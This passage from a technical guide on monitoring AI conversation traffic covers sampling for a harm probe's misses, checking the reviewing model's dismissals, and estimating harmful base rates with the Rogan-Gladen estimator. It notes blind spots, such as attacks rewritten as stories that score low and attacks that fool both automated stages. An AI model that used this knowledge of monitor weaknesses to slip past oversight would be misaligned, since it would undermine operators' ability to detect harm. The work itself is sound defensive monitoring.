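Operators should therefore set new thresholds using benign conversations, and regularly add conversations from recent traffic to the stored set. The anonymous study that Shire and Kim cite found that resetting a threshold works only if the benign prompts come from the same population the operator used to validate it.

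### Looking for misses

Misses raise no alarm, so the operator has to look for them. OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and also forwards a random 5% of the activity its probes don't flag.

In the running example, the probe leaves 9.8 million conversations a day unflagged, and five of them are harmful. A random 5% sample would be 490,000 conversations a day and would include, on average, one missed harmful conversation every four days. To check the sample, the reviewing model would have to read more than twice as many conversations as the probe sends it.

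The random sample would also produce false alarms. If the reviewing model's false-alarm rate on the sample were 0.96%, the most the budget allows on conversations that the probe flags, it would raise 4,700 a day, more than twice what the staff can review. The true number is probably far lower, because unflagged conversations look less suspicious. If the model meets its stricter limit of 0.48% on flagged conversations, and its scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the probe's, it would raise about 70 a day in the random sample. The operator should measure the false-alarm rate on a small sample before committing to 5%.

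The check is slow. In 90 days it would find about 22 misses, if the reviewing model recognised them all. The operator could then estimate that the probe misses about five conversations a day, with a 95% confidence interval from about three to seven. If the check found no misses in a month, the operator could be 95% confident that the probe was missing fewer than two conversations a day.

But the reviewing model won't recognise every attack the probe misses, and an attack that fools both goes undetected. Having people read a random sample of conversations avoids this problem in principle. At 100 conversations a day, however, they would come across one of the probe's misses about once every 54 years.

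**Stratified sampling** makes better use of the same effort. The operator sorts unflagged conversations into bands by score, samples some bands more heavily, and divides the number of misses found in each band by the share it sampled. Under the normal model, about 4.2 of the probe's five daily misses are among the 800,000 conversations just below its threshold. The other 0.8 are scattered among 9 million with lower scores. Here are three ways to choose 490,000 conversations a day:

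| Sampled from the 800,000 just below the threshold | Sampled from the other 9 million | Misses found in 90 days | Standard error of the estimated misses per day |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 40,000 | 450,000 | 22 | 1.05 |
| 200,000 | 290,000 | 97 | 0.68 |
| 400,000 | 90,000 | 191 | 0.98 |

The first row is the plain 5% sample. The last plan finds the most misses, which is useful for retraining the probe. But its estimate is hardly better than the plain sample's, because it samples only 1% of the low-scoring conversations, so each miss found there counts as 100. The middle plan gives the best estimate.

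The operator should always keep sampling some of the low scores. Under the normal model, few misses have low scores, but an attack rewritten as a story may score very low, and sampling only near the threshold would never find it.

People also need to check the reviewing model's dismissals. The model dismisses about 199,000 conversations a day that the probe flagged, and under the budget 15 of those are harmful. If people used their 960 spare reviews a day to read dismissed conversations at random, they would find a harmful one about every two weeks. They would find more by reading the conversations with the highest scores, but they should still read some at random so that the operator can estimate how many harmful ones remain.

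### Estimating the base rate

The operator also needs to know how many harmful conversations there are, because the same 80 confirmed cases could be 80% of 100 or 8% of 1,000. Epidemiologists have a similar problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. If *p* is the true base rate, the share of cases that test positive is

$$a = \text{TPR}\times p + \text{FPR}\times(1-p)$$

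and solving for *p* gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{a-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* points out that the estimator fails if the true positive rate equals the false positive rate, since the test then gives no information about who is ill.

With 2,000 alarms from 10 million conversations a day, an FPR of 0.0192% and a TPR of 80%, the formula correctly gives a base rate of 1 in 100,000, or 100 harmful conversations a day. But the formula subtracts the FPR from the alarm rate, which is only slightly higher at 0.02%, so a small error in the FPR changes the result a lot. If the FPR is really 0.0182%, there are about 225 harmful conversations a day. An FPR measured on a million benign conversations has a standard error of about 0.0014 percentage points, which corresponds to a standard error of about 170 harmful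 conversations a day. The raw alarm rate is therefore almost useless for estimating the base rate.

The correction works much better after people have reviewed the alarms, because most of the false ones are gone. Suppose reviewers receive 1,040 conversations a day, recognise 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly confirm 1% of the benign ones. If they confirm 81.6 a day on average, or 7.85%, the formula gives

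$$\hat{p} = \frac{0.0785-0.01}{0.90-0.01} \approx 0.077$$

or 80 harmful conversations in the queue. If the automated stages have a TPR of 80%, there were 100 in the traffic. The reviewers' own FPR still matters. If they wrongly confirm 3% instead of 1%, the same data imply only 58 harmful conversations in the queue and 72 in the traffic. The operator should therefore plant harmless conversations in the queue as well as harmful ones.

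Reviewers' error rates also depend on what they are reviewing. *From Alarms to Probabilities* applies the correction to vibration alarms in industrial machinery. On a set of especially hard cases, the reviewer's FPR was 58%. The paper therefore assumes an FPR of 5% to 10% for groups of easy cases and 15% to 30% for a group with many hard ones, and corrects each group separately. If the reviewer marks a smaller share of a group as positive than the assumed FPR, the formula gives a negative base rate, which the paper replaces with zero. For a safety monitor, such a zero would mean only that reviewers' errors had masked any harm present.

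The confidence interval should allow for uncertainty in the TPR and FPR as well as in the alarm count. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that several common methods treat both rates as known. Rogan and Gladen's interval allows for this uncertainty, but it relies on a normal approximation and performs poorly. An operator can instead draw thousands of plausible values for each rate, apply the formula to each set, and see how widely the results vary.

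The random checks provide a second estimate of the automated stages' TPR that doesn't depend on the stored harmful cases being typical of real attacks. The operator adds the harmful conversations in the queue to the estimated misses at each stage. With 80 in the queue, five missed by the probe and 15 missed by the reviewing model, the total is again 100. If the checks suggest that the probe is missing 12 a day, the total is 107 and the TPR is 75%, which is below the target even though the stored cases still give 80%.
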